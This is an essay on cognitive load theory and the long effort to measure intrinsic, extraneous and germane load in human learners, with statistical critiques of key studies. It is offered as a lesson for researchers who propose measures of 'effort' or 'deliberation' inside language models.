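# Measuring Effort in Language Models: Lessons from the Failed Measurement of Cognitive Load Types

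## Cognitive load theory and the question it raises for language models

Cognitive load theory is a theory in educational psychology about how the limits of human memory affect learning. John Sweller, a psychologist at the University of New South Wales, began to develop it in the 1980s, and designers of lessons and textbooks have since used it to help decide how to present new material. Its central claim is that people process new information in working memory, which holds only a small amount for a short time, and that instruction fails when it overloads working memory.

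By 1998 the theory divided the burden of learning into three kinds of load. Researchers spent years trying to measure the three separately, with only partial success, and since 2010 leading theorists have stopped treating one of them, germane load, as a separate load. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now raise a similar problem. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside these models, have proposed numbers as measures of a model's "effort", "difficulty" or "deliberation". Researchers who study human learning have already made one long attempt to match words like these to numbers, and its results are worth knowing before anyone tries again.

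### Working memory, schemas and interacting elements

Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas (1998) gave the theory its best-known form in *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design*. They estimated that working memory can hold about seven items, a figure that the psychologist George Miller proposed in 1956. People can probably compare or combine only two or three items at once, because the relations between items also take up working memory.

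Long-term memory has no known limit of this kind. According to the theory, it stores knowledge as schemas, which are organised pieces that a person can handle as one unit. The standard evidence comes from chess. Adriaan de Groot showed players a position from a real game for about five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. Grandmasters put most of the pieces back correctly, and weaker players far fewer. William Chase and Herbert Simon later repeated the test with pieces in random positions, and the masters' advantage disappeared. The masters had done better because they had learned thousands of real configurations, each of which could enter working memory as a single item, and not because they had a larger working memory.

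How heavily a task loads working memory therefore depends on how many items the learner has to process at once. Sweller (1994), in *Cognitive Load Theory, Learning Difficulty, and Instructional Design*, called this element interactivity and illustrated it with two examples from language learning. A long vocabulary list is low in element interactivity because a student can learn the word for "cat" without thinking about the word for "dog". Learning the whole list may still take weeks, so a task can be hard without loading working memory much. Word order is high in element interactivity. To learn that English allows "when learning English" but not "English when learning", a student has to consider all three words together, because the rule is about their positions relative to each other.

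Sweller also showed how to count the interacting elements in a task. A student learning to turn a/b = c into a = cb must multiply the left side by b, do the same to the right side, see that the new equation is ab/b = cb, cancel the b's on the left, and arrive at a = cb. These are five elements, and none is much use without the others. For an adult who learned algebra long ago, the whole procedure is one element. For a beginner who does not yet know that multiplying a/b by b gives ab/b, the first step becomes two elements, making six in total. Because the count depends on the learner as well as the material, Sweller concluded that element interactivity cannot be measured precisely without reference to the learner. An experimenter can only estimate it, based on assumptions about what the learner knows.

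### From one load to three

Cognitive load theory began with an experiment in the early 1980s, when Sweller and two research students asked undergraduates to turn a starting number into a goal number using only two operations, multiplying by 3 and subtracting a fixed number. The only solution to each problem was to alternate the two operations until reaching the goal number. Sweller (2023), in *The Development of Cognitive Load Theory*, recalls that participants solved most of the problems, some of which took ten moves, but very few noticed that they had been alternating the operations.

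His explanation was based on means-ends analysis, the usual human strategy for an unfamiliar problem. The solver compares the present state with the goal, looks for an operation that will narrow the gap, and repeats. This is a good way to reach the goal, but the solver has to keep the present state, the goal, the gap and the possible operations in mind at once. Sweller (1988), in *Cognitive Load During Problem Solving*, argued that this leaves less capacity for acquiring schemas. One remedy was to remove the specific goal. Students told to "find the value of as many angles as possible" in a geometry figure, instead of one particular angle, had no gap to narrow, and repeated experiments found that they learned more.

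The 1988 theory did not yet sort load into types. It dealt with what Sweller later called extraneous load, which is working memory load that learning does not require and that comes from how the material is presented or what the student has to do with it. Much of the early research looked for sources of this load, and the findings were less orderly than textbook summaries suggest. Students who studied worked examples in algebra did better on later tests than students who solved the same problems themselves, but for several years the same advantage did not appear in geometry and physics. Sweller's group eventually blamed the layout, which made students look back and forth between a diagram and the statements beneath it. Putting the statements into the diagram restored the advantage. That remedy did not work for a diagram of blood flow that students could understand without any text, but deleting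 the text helped.

Other failures had a different source, and explaining them led to the second type of load. Sweller and his colleague Paul Chandler compared two computer skills. Numerical control programming, as they taught it, involved moving an object on a coordinate system, and students had to understand both axes together to make sense of a diagonal move. Word processing consisted of commands that students could learn separately, such as inserting and deleting text. Merging text and diagrams helped with the first skill but made no difference with the second, although word processing may well take longer to learn. Sweller's 1994 paper explained this by adding intrinsic load, the load due to the complexity of the material relative to what the student already knows. When intrinsic load is low, students have capacity to spare, so a clumsy layout does no harm.

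Sweller has given two accounts of the order of these events. In the 2023 account, he and his colleagues drew the distinction because effects seemed to appear and disappear at random. *Story of a Research Program* (Sweller, 2016) presents it as a prediction that experiments then confirmed. The difference matters a little, because a concept introduced to explain away failures needs a fresh test. The 1994 paper fits the second version somewhat better, since it gives a way to estimate element interactivity from the material and the learner before anyone sees a test score. In both versions, there was a definite pattern of results for intrinsic load to explain.

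Germane load started with weaker evidence. The 1998 paper introduced it to describe the effort of building schemas, and cited recent studies in which instructors had got students to put in more of that effort. But Sweller wrote in 2023 that the idea "was not generated from data" and that it had seemed plausible and interesting. *A Systematic Meta-analysis of the Reliability and Validity of Subjective Cognitive Load* (Krieglstein, Beege and colleagues, 2022) says instead that theorists added it to accommodate some findings. Both accounts can be true if the findings fitted germane load but didn't require it. That is roughly Sweller's current view, since he thinks the other two loads can explain all the available data.

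### The three loads as a sum

As the definitions stood in 1998, intrinsic load came from the interacting elements of the material, given the learner's expertise, and no teaching method could change it. Extraneous load was the effort of coping with poorly designed instruction, and a designer should cut it. Germane load was the effort that contributes to the construction of schemas, and a designer should raise it, for instance by leaving gaps in a worked example so that the student has to fill them in. (Students, the paper notes, often skip worked examples until they get stuck.)

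Several studies cast doubt on the claim that instruction cannot change intrinsic load. *Cognitive load theory, educational research, and instructional design* (De Jong, 2009) describes studies in which researchers lowered intrinsic load by teaching elements in isolation first or by moving from simple to complex versions of a task. Arguably, these methods change what the student is learning at a given moment, or what the student already knows when the full task arrives, without changing the complexity of the full task. That reply is fair, but it makes the boundary of intrinsic load depend on where one takes the task to begin and end.

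Sweller and colleagues also claimed that the three loads add up, and that learning goes well only if the total stays within the capacity of working memory:

intrinsic load + extraneous load + germane load ≤ working memory capacity

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a student has a capacity of 10. The material takes 5 and a bad layout takes another 4, which leaves 1 for building schemas. A better layout that takes only 1 leaves 4. If the material takes only 2, the bad layout still leaves 4, and redesigning it may bring no visible gain. This is how the theory explains the word-processing result. But adding these loads requires a common unit for the complexity of algebra, the search for an angle in a diagram and the work of forming a schema, which the 1998 statement of the theory did not supply.

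Additivity is an empirical claim, and some researchers have treated it as one, including Park (2010) in the doctoral dissertation *Testing the additivity hypothesis of cognitive load theory*. It is awkward to test because, as Krieglstein and colleagues point out, it holds only while the total load is below capacity. Near the limit, a rise in extraneous load reduces germane load because no capacity is left for it. Two loads that are unrelated in an easy lesson may thus move in opposite directions in a hard one, so a researcher who does not know how close the students are to their limit cannot tell which pattern the theory predicts.

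Sweller identified a second difficulty in 1994, before the concept of germane load was introduced. He wrote that the distinction between intrinsic and extraneous load is irrelevant to the student, because learning is difficult if the load is high, whatever the source. If students mainly notice the total, then asking them how hard a lesson felt will not show how much each type of load contributed.

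### What it takes to measure something unobserved

Intrinsic load is a construct, an unobserved quantity that a measure is meant to capture. An operationalisation is a procedure that turns a construct into a number, and one construct can have many. To measure intrinsic load, a researcher might count interacting elements, ask students to rate the material's complexity, or give them a second task at the same time and see how much their performance on the second task suffers.

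Reliability is how consistent a measure is with itself. If a questionnaire has four items about confusing layout, and students who score high on one also score high on the other three, the questionnaire is reliable in this sense. It would be equally reliable if all four items actually measured boredom.

Validity, which is whether the number reflects the construct, is harder to establish. Convergent validity means that different measures of the same construct agree, so the element count and the students' ratings of complexity should rise together. Discriminant validity means that measures of different constructs do not agree too closely. If ratings of intrinsic and extraneous load always rise and fall together, the two scales may be measuring the same thing. But the material may also be high in both loads. Krieglstein and colleagues give the example of biochemical processes, which are complex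 in themselves and impossible to draw simply, so a student may correctly rate both loads as high. Telling these explanations apart requires an experiment that changes the layout but not the content, or the reverse, because a correlation between the scales is consistent with both.

### The parts of a language model

A language model is a program that continues a text. It cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; "when learning English" is about three tokens. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer revises every token's vector using the vectors of the tokens that came before. A token's vector after a given layer is called its hidden state at that layer, so a text of 100 tokens produces 4,000 hidden states in a model with 40 layers. The model uses the last token's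 final hidden state to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It selects one, adds it to the text, and goes through the layers again to produce the next.

Many current models also write text, called a reasoning trace, before their final answer. On a mathematics problem, the model might set out an equation, try a substitution, drop it and try another. The trace can run to thousands of tokens. In a standard model, each token goes through the same number of layers, whether it is the obvious next word or the crucial step of a proof, so the model does more computation on a question mainly by writing more tokens.

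Such a model is much easier to observe than a student. A researcher who has a copy of it can record every hidden state, ask it the same question a thousand times, or change a single number partway through the computation and see what happens to the answer. Researchers have built measures from the length of the trace, the layer at which a prediction settles, and what a small classifier can predict from the hidden states. They seldom have trouble computing these measures or reproducing the results.

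Effort, for a person or a model, means the resources actually used on a task. Difficulty means how likely a given solver is to fail, or how hard someone judges the task to be. Deliberation means intermediate processing that weighs or derives something and affects the answer. All three are constructs, as the three types of cognitive load were, and even a complete record of a model's arithmetic has no parts labelled with these names. When a researcher calls a number a model's effort, difficulty or deliberation, what would show that it measures that and nothing else? A long trace, for example, might come from a model working through a hard problem or from training that happened to favour wordy answers, and a token count would not distinguish the two.

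## Demand, effort and difficulty in human learners

Cognitive load researchers distinguished what a task requires from what a learner puts into it well before they had a good measure of either. Paas and Van Merriënboer (1994), in *Instructional Control of Cognitive Load in the Training of Complex Cognitive Tasks*, proposed assessing three things. Mental load is the demand imposed by the task and its surroundings. Mental effort is the capacity the person actually allocates to the task. Performance is how well the person does, for example in errors and speed.

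They used two mazes as an illustration. Maze A is more complex than maze B, so by their definition its mental load is higher for everyone. Most people will put more effort into A and still do worse on it. But some may dismiss A and try hard at B, and people who have practised A and never seen B will spend more effort on B. With enough extra effort, people may do as well on A as on B. This is the main reason for measuring effort. If students work harder as a task becomes more demanding, their scores can stay level, and a researcher who looks only at scores will miss the extra effort.

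Difficulty was not on the list, but questionnaires soon included it. It can mean that a student is likely to fail or that the student judges the task to be hard. Neither shows how much effort the student put in. Someone who gives up on maze A after ten seconds has found it difficult in both senses but has made almost no effort.

Later papers blurred these distinctions. De Jong points out that Paas and Van Merriënboer had treated mental load as independent of the person, while a 2003 review by Paas and others cited their article for the view that it comes from the interaction of task and person. In 2002, Kirschner separated load from effort but, in the same article, defined extraneous load as "the effort required to process poorly designed instruction". Learners may also have some control over extraneous load. Gerjets and Scheiter found that a sharp cut in study time did not impair learning,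 and suggested that students under time pressure had chosen to ignore distracting information. Such control would make it harder to class intrinsic and extraneous load as load, on the grounds that the learner has to bear them, and germane load as effort, on the grounds that the learner decides how to use the remaining capacity.

### Is the load in the material or in the learner?

De Jong's most basic objection is that intrinsic and germane load are different kinds of things. In the 1998 theory, intrinsic load belongs to the material and germane load is something the learner does, so adding them is a little like adding the steepness of a hill to the work of climbing it. De Jong argues that material by itself cannot contribute to cognitive load. A worksheet puts no load on working memory until someone starts to relate the elements on it.

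If intrinsic load is really the load of processing the material, it is hard to tell apart from germane load, because relating elements to make sense of a page is very close to relating them to build a schema. De Jong thinks the difference may be one of degree, or may not exist. The sum of the loads is also in doubt, now because the two processes can affect each other. A student who has made sense of the material will find it easier to go on and build a schema, and if one process makes the other easier, the load of doing both is not the sum of their separate loads.

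As in Sweller's algebra example, the same page can hold several elements for a beginner and only one for a practised adult. Intrinsic load therefore depends on the reader as well as the page. Cognitive load theorists already account for this. *A Cognitive Load Theory Approach to Defining and Measuring Task Complexity* (2023) treats complexity as depending on both the structure of the information and the person's knowledge.

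This answers part of de Jong's objection. Intrinsic load can be a relation between a page and a reader: the load that someone with this knowledge would bear if they worked through the whole page. This is a good notion of demand, and it explains how an unread page can be hard. But only what a reader actually processes can use up working memory. If the beginner looks out of the window, the page imposes no load, although its demand is unchanged. A sum that is supposed to stay below working memory capacity therefore has to be a sum of actual processing.

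De Jong also doubts that counting elements captures everything that makes material hard. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves disks between pegs, usually until all of them are on one peg. Klahr and Robinson found that children had much more trouble when the disks had to end up spread over all the pegs, though the number of moves was the same. A defender of the theory could reply, perhaps rightly, that the number of moves is not the number of things a child has to keep in mind at once. But the defender would then need a way to count those things that does not start from how often the children failed.

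Richard Mayer, a psychologist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, answered de Jong in the same journal. Mayer (2009), in *Seeking a science of instruction*, accepted that many of the criticisms were relevant but complained that de Jong had offered little direction for where to go next. His own theory treats all three loads as kinds of processing:

- Extraneous processing does not serve the aim of the lesson, and comes from unhelpful design or from characteristics of the learner.
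- Essential processing represents the presented material in working memory, and comes from the material's complexity.
- Generative processing makes sense of the material, and comes from the learner's motivation.

Mayer argued that having to explain load in terms of processing is an improvement to the theory, not a shortcoming. This does remove the mismatch between material and activity, but only by accepting de Jong's premise that load exists only in processing, and the boundary de Jong worried about remains. Mayer's essential processing includes "some initial organizing" and his generative processing includes "further organizing", so it is unclear where the first ends and the second begins. Mayer regards this as partly a matter for measurement, citing an experiment in which different instruments responded to the three kinds of processing.

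### One scale, many questions

The most common measure in this research is a single question. In a 1992 study of statistics students, Fred Paas asked them to rate their mental effort from 1, "very, very low mental effort", to 9, "very, very high mental effort". *Measurement of Cognitive Load in Instructional Research* (Paas, Van Merriënboer and Adam, 1994) describes this scale as a modified version of a 1972 scale for perceived task difficulty, which ran from "very, very easy" to "very, very difficult".

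In the 1992 study, 42 students received the same 12 practice problems. One group solved all of them. For two of every three problems, a second group studied worked-out solutions and a third completed partly worked-out ones. All the students then took tests with new problems, some similar to the practice problems and some quite different. On the less familiar test, students who had solved every practice problem rated their effort at 5.6 on average, compared with 4.1 for those who had studied worked-out solutions and 3.6 for those who had completed partial ones. Ratings also rose with the complexity of the problems, from an average of 2.4 in practice to 4.4 on the less familiar test.

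So the scale responds to something, but the original difficulty scale might well have given the same pattern, since students who are badly prepared for a complex problem will probably find it harder as well as put more effort into it. The groups' ratings also did not differ during practice, where the theory most clearly predicts that worked examples will lower the load. De Jong notes that the 1994 evaluation, which called the scale sensitive, did not mention this.

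The ratings were consistent across problems, with reliability coefficients of .90 in the 1992 study and .82 in a second one (1 would be perfect consistency). De Jong finds this only partly reassuring. If effort depends on how a particular student gets on with a particular problem, different problems should take more effort for different students, which would lower the consistency. A high coefficient could partly reflect a student's habit of giving high or low numbers. Paas, Van Merriënboer and Adam wrote that their data could not assess the ratings' validity. The 2003 review nevertheless credited their analysis with establishing it, but de Jong found no evidence of validity in that analysis.

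Other researchers adopted the scale and changed it. Some used 5 points, others 7, 10 or 100. More seriously, they changed the question:

- Ayres asked how easy or difficult the task was and reported the answers as mental effort.
- Pollock and colleagues asked how easy or difficult it was "to learn and understand" some electrical tests, which combines learning with understanding.
- Moreno asked how helpful and difficult a program was, and also labelled the result mental effort.

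The choice among these questions matters because students answer them differently. Kester and colleagues asked separately about the effort students experienced during learning and the effort they needed to understand the subject. The teaching method affected the first rating but not the second. Van Gog and Paas concluded in 2008 that questions about effort and questions about difficulty can give "completely opposite" results when researchers combine the ratings with test scores.

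Even where the number of points is the same, a score has no fixed meaning. In one experiment by Pollock and colleagues (2002), the condition with the best results had an average load rating of about 3 out of 7. Kablan and Erden (2008) found a lower average, 2.5 out of 7, in the condition with the worst results, although both teams regarded low scores as good for learning. The students, the material and the questions differed between the studies, so each team could compare its own conditions, but nobody can read a rating of 3 as high or low by itself. Even so, a commentator on another study took averages between 4.38 and 5.63 out of 7 as support for the view that the material had overloaded the students.

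The ratings often failed to follow performance, too. De Jong lists 14 studies in which groups differed in how well they did but not in their load ratings, and two in which the ratings differed but performance did not. Such a gap can be genuine, as the mazes show, but de Jong objects that researchers tended to explain it by outside factors such as motivation and never questioned the scale.

### Combining effort with performance

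If neither effort nor performance can be understood alone, the obvious step is to put them together. Paas and van Merriënboer (1993), in *The Efficiency of Instructional Conditions*, did this with a formula that many later studies have used:

E = (P − R) / √2

P is the performance score and R is the effort rating, both standardised. To standardise a score, the researcher subtracts the average for the study and divides by the standard deviation, so that 0 is average and +1 is one standard deviation above it. Each group becomes a point on a graph, with effort on the horizontal axis and performance on the vertical. The diagonal line P = R represents an efficiency of zero, and E is the distance from the point to that line, measured at right angles. The √2 comes from the slope of the line: a point that is 1 unit directly above a 45-degree line is only 1/√2, or about 0.71, away from it by the shortest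 route. (The original version used the absolute value of R − P and then a rule for the sign. Most later authors use the simpler form above.)

Four invented groups show what the formula does.

| Group | P | R | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good results, little effort | +1 | −1 | +1.41 |
| Good results, much effort | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Poor results, little effort | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Poor results, much effort | −1 | +1 | −1.41 |

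The formula works well at the extremes. In the middle, students who worked hard and learned a lot get the same score as students who did little and learned little. Most teachers would prefer one of these outcomes to the other. Moreno and Valdez met this problem in a study of how students learn about lightning. They expected students who put a set of pictures in order themselves to do better and report more load than students who received the pictures in order. Because they expected both, they could not predict a difference in efficiency.

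The formula also treats one standard deviation of effort as worth one standard deviation of performance, which is a value judgement. Because both scores are relative to the other participants in a study, E values cannot be compared across studies. Tuovinen and Paas (2004), in *Exploring Multidimensional Approaches to the Efficiency of Instructional Conditions*, restate the sound idea behind the formula, that a level of load is meaningful only alongside the corresponding level of performance. That is a reason to report both numbers, but the formula combines them into one.

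The original efficiency formula used the effort ratings that students gave during the test, so a high E meant that they could apply what they had learned with little effort. Most later studies instead used ratings from the learning phase, which concern the effort of acquiring the knowledge. Two studies that report "efficiency" can therefore be measuring different things.

### Load over time, and the missing limit

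Load can change from minute to minute. The 2003 review, drawing on work by Xie and Salvendy, distinguished instantaneous, peak, average and accumulated load. Instantaneous load is the load at a given moment, and peak load is the highest value it reaches. Average load is the mean over a period, and accumulated load is the total.

Peak demand can rank two lessons differently from average or total demand. Suppose a student with a capacity of 10 units could take either of two ten-minute lessons. The steady lesson requires 6 units in every minute, so its peak and average are both 6 and its total is 60. The uneven lesson requires 4 units for nine minutes and 12 for one minute, so its average is 4.8 and its total is 48. Both are lower than in the steady lesson, but only the uneven lesson overloads the student, in the minute that requires 12 units. If the rest of the lesson depends on a step taught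 in that minute, the student may learn very little.

De Jong points out that a theory of overload needs measures of instantaneous load. Most studies instead ask a single question after the lesson, and it is unclear what students are reporting when they answer. According to the 2003 review, a rating of 5 from someone who worked for five minutes may not mean the same as a 5 from someone who worked for ten. Asking more often helps, though the average of many ratings may not match the student's own estimate of the average at the end.

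Bodily measures could in principle track load continuously. In the second study they evaluated, Paas, Van Merriënboer and Adam recorded variations in heart rate while students worked on geometry problems. The recordings distinguished mental work from rest, but not practice problems from the harder test problems. Recordings from the four rest periods should have been similar, but the correlations between them were only .22 to .45. Later studies have had better results with related measures, and pupil size appears to be more sensitive. Reaction time on a second task that students do during the lesson also tracks load as it occurs. Few studies of learning have used either pupil size or reaction time to measure load.

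Overload means that the requirement exceeds the capacity, so even with better timing, researchers would need to know a student's capacity to identify it. The usual scales only show that one condition scored higher than another, which could happen whether every condition overloaded its students or none did. Tests of working memory capacity exist, but cognitive load researchers have hardly ever used them. In one exception, Lusk and colleagues found in 2009 that students with low capacity suffered most when a multimedia lesson was not divided into segments. This fits the theory, but it doesn't show what share of a student's capacity a rating of 6 out of 9 represents. De Jong adds that the theory doesn't specify clearly whether load is such a share. If presenting material in both pictures and speech makes more capacity available, it is unclear whether the load goes down or only the proportion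 of capacity it takes up.

### Recent attempts to separate effort from load

Newer research has examined what people are reporting when they rate their effort. *The Relation Between Perceived Mental Effort, Monitoring Judgments, and Learning Outcomes* (David, Biwer and colleagues, 2024) is a meta-analysis of earlier studies. Learners who perceived more effort tended to think they had learned less (a coefficient of −.19), and learners who thought they had learned more tended to have better results (.29). Perceived effort was related to results only indirectly, through these judgements (−.05). Students seem to take a feeling of effort as a sign that learning is going badly, and the feeling alone is a very weak indicator of how much they learned.

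A weak overall relation could also come from combining effort that a student chooses to invest, which may help learning, with a feeling of strain, which may accompany confusion. Grund, Fries and colleagues (2024), in *When is Learning “Effortful”?*, argue for separating effort due to complex material, effort due to frustrated psychological needs, and effort that a learner decides to allocate.

In *Developing the Mental Effort and Load–Translingual Scale (MEL-TS)*, Endres, Bender and colleagues (2025) tried to build the distinction into a questionnaire that works in several languages. In German, for example, "es war anstrengend" means that something was strenuous, while "ich habe mich angestrengt" means that I made an effort. In interviews, speakers of all six languages in the project could relate to the distinction, though the Chinese speakers found it subtle. The effort scale has items such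 as "I worked hard on this activity", and the load scale has items such as "Working on this activity was mentally demanding".

The researchers tested the English, Chinese and German versions of the scales on 131 people, who each solved eight mathematics problems. The problems were simple or complex. Some appeared beside distracting videos about a television series, and some came with a story, feedback and a small cash bonus for a correct answer. If the scales measure different things, the distraction should raise only the load ratings, and the bonus should raise only the effort ratings.

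Complexity had a very large effect on load ratings (η² = .65, where .14 counts as large) and also raised effort ratings (.21), which is reasonable if people try harder at harder problems. The distraction raised load ratings slightly (.03) and did not noticeably change effort ratings. When the researchers looked at each language separately, the distraction affected load ratings only among the English speakers. The bonus had no overall effect on effort ratings but raised them for the complex problems (.05), a result the researchers had not predicted and found in further analysis. They suggest that nobody needs to try hard at an easy problem, with or without a bonus. This is plausible, and they count the test as passed, but they proposed the explanation after seeing the data, so it needs a separate experiment. Among the English speakers, the bonus had no effect on effort ratings and showed some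 sign of shifting load ratings instead.

Endres and colleagues also asked how difficult each problem was. These difficulty ratings correlated at .77 with the load ratings, so the two overlap a great deal. The researchers argue that they are still distinct because the distraction affected load ratings but not difficulty ratings. However, the effect on load was small and only just statistically significant. Finding a significant effect on one rating and not the other also doesn't show that the ratings responded differently, which would require a direct test of the difference between the two effects.

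## The attempts to measure the three loads separately

A single effort rating cannot separate the effects of content and layout, so some researchers inferred the source of the load from the results. When students reported a lot of effort but learned little, the researchers blamed the design of the lesson. Klepsch, Schmitz and Seufert (2017) point out in *Development and Validation of Two Instruments Measuring Intrinsic, Extraneous, and Germane Cognitive Load* that hard content could produce the same pattern. Inferences of this kind also easily become circular. In 2011, Kirschner and colleagues wrote that reliable and valid measures of the three loads had become "the holy grail" of the field.

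Some researchers looked for signs that several existing measures each responded to a different load. Others wrote questionnaires with separate questions for each load. Both groups had to show that their measures changed independently when the loads did.

### What a dissociation can show

A single dissociation, in which a manipulation changes one measure but not another, does not show that the two measure different things, because one may be less sensitive. Suppose a room has two thermometers, one marked in tenths of a degree and the other in whole degrees. Warming the room by 0.3 degrees changes the reading on the first but may not change the reading on the second, even though both measure temperature.

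In a double dissociation, one manipulation changes only the first measure and another changes only the second. For example, heating a room moves a thermometer but not a barometer, while an approaching storm may move only the barometer. A difference in sensitivity can't explain this pattern, because if both instruments measured the same thing, anything that moved the less sensitive one should also move the more sensitive one. However, two measures can respond differently even if both depend on a single total load. For example, a difficulty rating at the end of a lesson may miss a brief overload that slowed students' reactions in the middle. A double dissociation also doesn't settle what to call the two things it separates.

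To show that three measures capture the three loads separately, a researcher has to vary each load in turn and record all three measures every time, which gives nine results. Each measure should respond to its own load and less, or not at all, to the other two.

A claim that one measure responds less than another needs its own test. Suppose extra text on the screen raises response times by 0.50 standard deviations and effort ratings by 0.30, and each estimate has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of 0.20. The effect on response times is 2.5 standard errors from zero, which is statistically significant by the usual threshold of about 2. The effect on effort ratings, at 1.5 standard errors, is not. These two results don't establish that the text affected the measures differently. The difference between the effects is only 0.20. If the errors are independent, its standard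 error is √(0.20² + 0.20²), or about 0.28, so the difference is 0.7 standard errors from zero and the two effects could easily be equal. When the same students supply both measures, the errors are usually correlated and the standard error changes, but the researcher still has to test the difference.

### One lesson, three measures

The best-known attempt to separate the loads with different instruments is the one Mayer cited in his reply to de Jong. In *A comparison of three measures of cognitive load*, DeLeeuw and Mayer (2008) ran two experiments with a total of 155 college students who knew little about electric motors. The students learned how a motor works from a narrated animation.

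To raise extraneous load, the researchers showed some students the text of the explanation on screen while they listened to it. To vary intrinsic load, they had every student hear both simple sentences and complex ones, which required holding more concepts in mind at once. The researchers did not manipulate germane load but inferred it from a transfer test after the lesson, in which students had to apply what they had learned. They split the students at the median score and treated the upper half as having had high germane load and the lower half as having had low germane load.

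The study used three measures of load. During the lesson, students pressed a key as soon as they noticed the screen's background colour change, and slow responses counted as a sign of load. They also rated their mental effort at eight points in the lesson and the lesson's difficulty at the end.

DeLeeuw and Mayer found that response times were most sensitive to the redundant text, effort ratings to sentence complexity, and difficulty ratings to whether learners had high or low transfer scores. They also found that the three measures generally had low correlations with each other. They concluded that the measures captured different aspects of cognitive load, consistent with a theory of three loads.

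The evidence for germane load is the weakest. Students who did well on the transfer test had rated the lesson as less difficult, and the researchers treated this lower rating as the marker of high germane load. But students who understand a lesson will usually find it easier, whether or not they have put extra work into building schemas. It is also odd for a higher load to produce a lower difficulty rating. A student who already knew a little about magnets, or who learned quickly, would have been classed as having high germane load without bearing any more load than the others.

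One of the nine results is missing. Students rated difficulty only once, after hearing both simple and complex sentences, so the data cannot show how sentence complexity affects difficulty ratings. Because complexity may well affect them more than anything else does, there is no basis for calling difficulty ratings a special measure of germane load.

The evidence that effort ratings measure intrinsic load is also weak. In Experiment 2, redundant text, which was meant to raise extraneous load, increased effort ratings by 0.35 standard deviations (d = 0.35). Sentence complexity, the manipulation of intrinsic load, increased them by only 0.16.

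Response times have the best claim to measuring extraneous load separately, but the students had to see a colour change, and those with text on the screen may have noticed it later because they were reading as well as watching the animation. More complex sentences added nothing to the screen, so they would not have caused this delay. To rule out this explanation, the researchers could have used a sound as the signal, or a source of extraneous load that students did not have to look at.

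Low correlations between the measures do not show much either. Unreliable measures correlate weakly even when they capture the same thing. If two measures each have a reliability of .50, their expected correlation is at most .50. People also differ in how fast they press keys and how readily they give high ratings. These differences can hide a shared response to load, because a quick person who always gives high ratings will look lightly loaded on the speed measure and heavily loaded on the rating.

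The low correlations do give another reason not to treat effort ratings, difficulty ratings and response times as interchangeable.

### The replication

Zu, Hutson and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment in *Using eye movements to measure intrinsic, extraneous, and germane load* and reported that they had replicated its main results. The same four researchers had published a shorter study with this design, *Use of Eye-Tracking Technology to Investigate Cognitive Load Theory* (2018). For that study, they recruited 51 students from a physics class for future elementary school teachers and analysed data from 46 of them. They also interpreted those results as agreeing with the original experiment.

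Their averages and standard deviations give the following effect sizes (d). The last column compares the 18 students who scored above the mean on the transfer test with the 28 who scored below it.

| Measure | Redundant text | Complex sentences | High transfer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response time | .66 | .02 | .12 |
| Effort rating | .65 | .32 | −.06 |
| Difficulty rating | .12 | not measured | −.65 |

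The redundant text affected effort ratings about as much as it affected response times. It raised effort ratings by 1.04 points on the nine-point scale, about twice as much as complex sentences did (0.47 points). Yet Zu and colleagues concluded that effort ratings were most sensitive to intrinsic load.

The statistical test gave a much larger F for complexity (24.9) than for redundancy (6.7). F compares the size of an effect with the noise around it. Each student rated both simple and complex sentences, so the test for complexity compared students with themselves and wasn't affected by some people giving high ratings to everything. The test for redundancy compared different students, so this noise remained. The larger F therefore means that the effect of complexity was easier to detect, not that complexity changed the ratings more.

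The remaining evidence shows only one part of a double dissociation. Complex sentences raised effort ratings but barely changed response times, while redundant text raised both. For a double dissociation, redundant text would have had to slow responses without raising effort ratings. If both measures reflected only total load, complex sentences should probably have slowed responses a little, so the pattern does suggest that the measures differ somehow. But the difference could easily arise because the response task was visual. Students without text spent 86% of their time looking at the animation, compared with only 38% for students with text.

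The team also looked for eye movements that could track each load during the lesson. They proposed the average length of a fixation (a pause of the eye on one spot) for extraneous load, the number of jumps between text and animation for intrinsic load, and the peak speed of the eye's jumps for germane load. Students with on-screen text had shorter fixations, but this may only be because reading involves shorter pauses than watching an animation. Jumps between text and animation are possible only when there is text, so nobody can test whether adding text changes their number.

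The proposed measure of germane load has a statistical problem. Judging from the reported figures, the analysis treated eight sentences from each of 46 students as 368 independent observations. But each student belonged to only one transfer group, so the comparison is really between 18 students and 28 others, and students in the two groups may move their eyes at different speeds for reasons unrelated to the lesson.

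Zu's later Purdue University dissertation, *Using Multiple Ways to Investigate Cognitive Load Theory*, is more cautious about what this design can show. It describes a replication that manipulated intrinsic and extraneous load and "indirectly ascertained" germane load. It also compares two models of the data and finds support for Sweller's 2010 version of the theory, in which germane load is no longer a separate load. Work with this design has thus been used to support both that version and the earlier one with three loads.

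### Asking students about each load

Questionnaires are more direct. In 2009, Cierniak and colleagues used one question for each load: how difficult the content was (intrinsic), how difficult it was to learn with the material (extraneous), and how much the students had concentrated (germane). According to Klepsch and colleagues, the answers fitted the performance data, but Cierniak's team did not test the questions on a wide range of lessons.

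The wording requires students to make the distinction that Sweller had called irrelevant to them. To do so, they have to imagine the same content in a better layout, which is hard if they do not yet understand the content.

Another questionnaire from 2009, by Eysink and colleagues, had six questions, nearly all about how easy or difficult something was. To measure germane load, they asked how easy or difficult the content was to understand. This is very close to their question for intrinsic load, which was about the difficulty of the subject.

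The most widely used questionnaire came four years later, when Leppink, Paas and colleagues (2013) wrote ten items for statistics lectures in *Development of an instrument for measuring different types of cognitive load*. Three items concern the complexity of the topics, formulas and concepts, three concern unclear or ineffective explanations, and the four germane items ask how much the lecture improved the student's understanding.

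They checked the structure of the questionnaire with factor analysis, which uses a few unobserved variables, called factors, to explain why some answers rise and fall together. In data from 56 PhD students, the items formed three groups, as intended. The researchers then ran a confirmatory factor analysis, specifying the groups in advance and testing how well those groups fitted new data from three bachelor's-level lectures, with 171, 136 and 148 students. They also ran a randomised experiment with 58 first-year students. They reported that all the results supported three factors, though Krieglstein and colleagues count the support as only partial in two of the studies.

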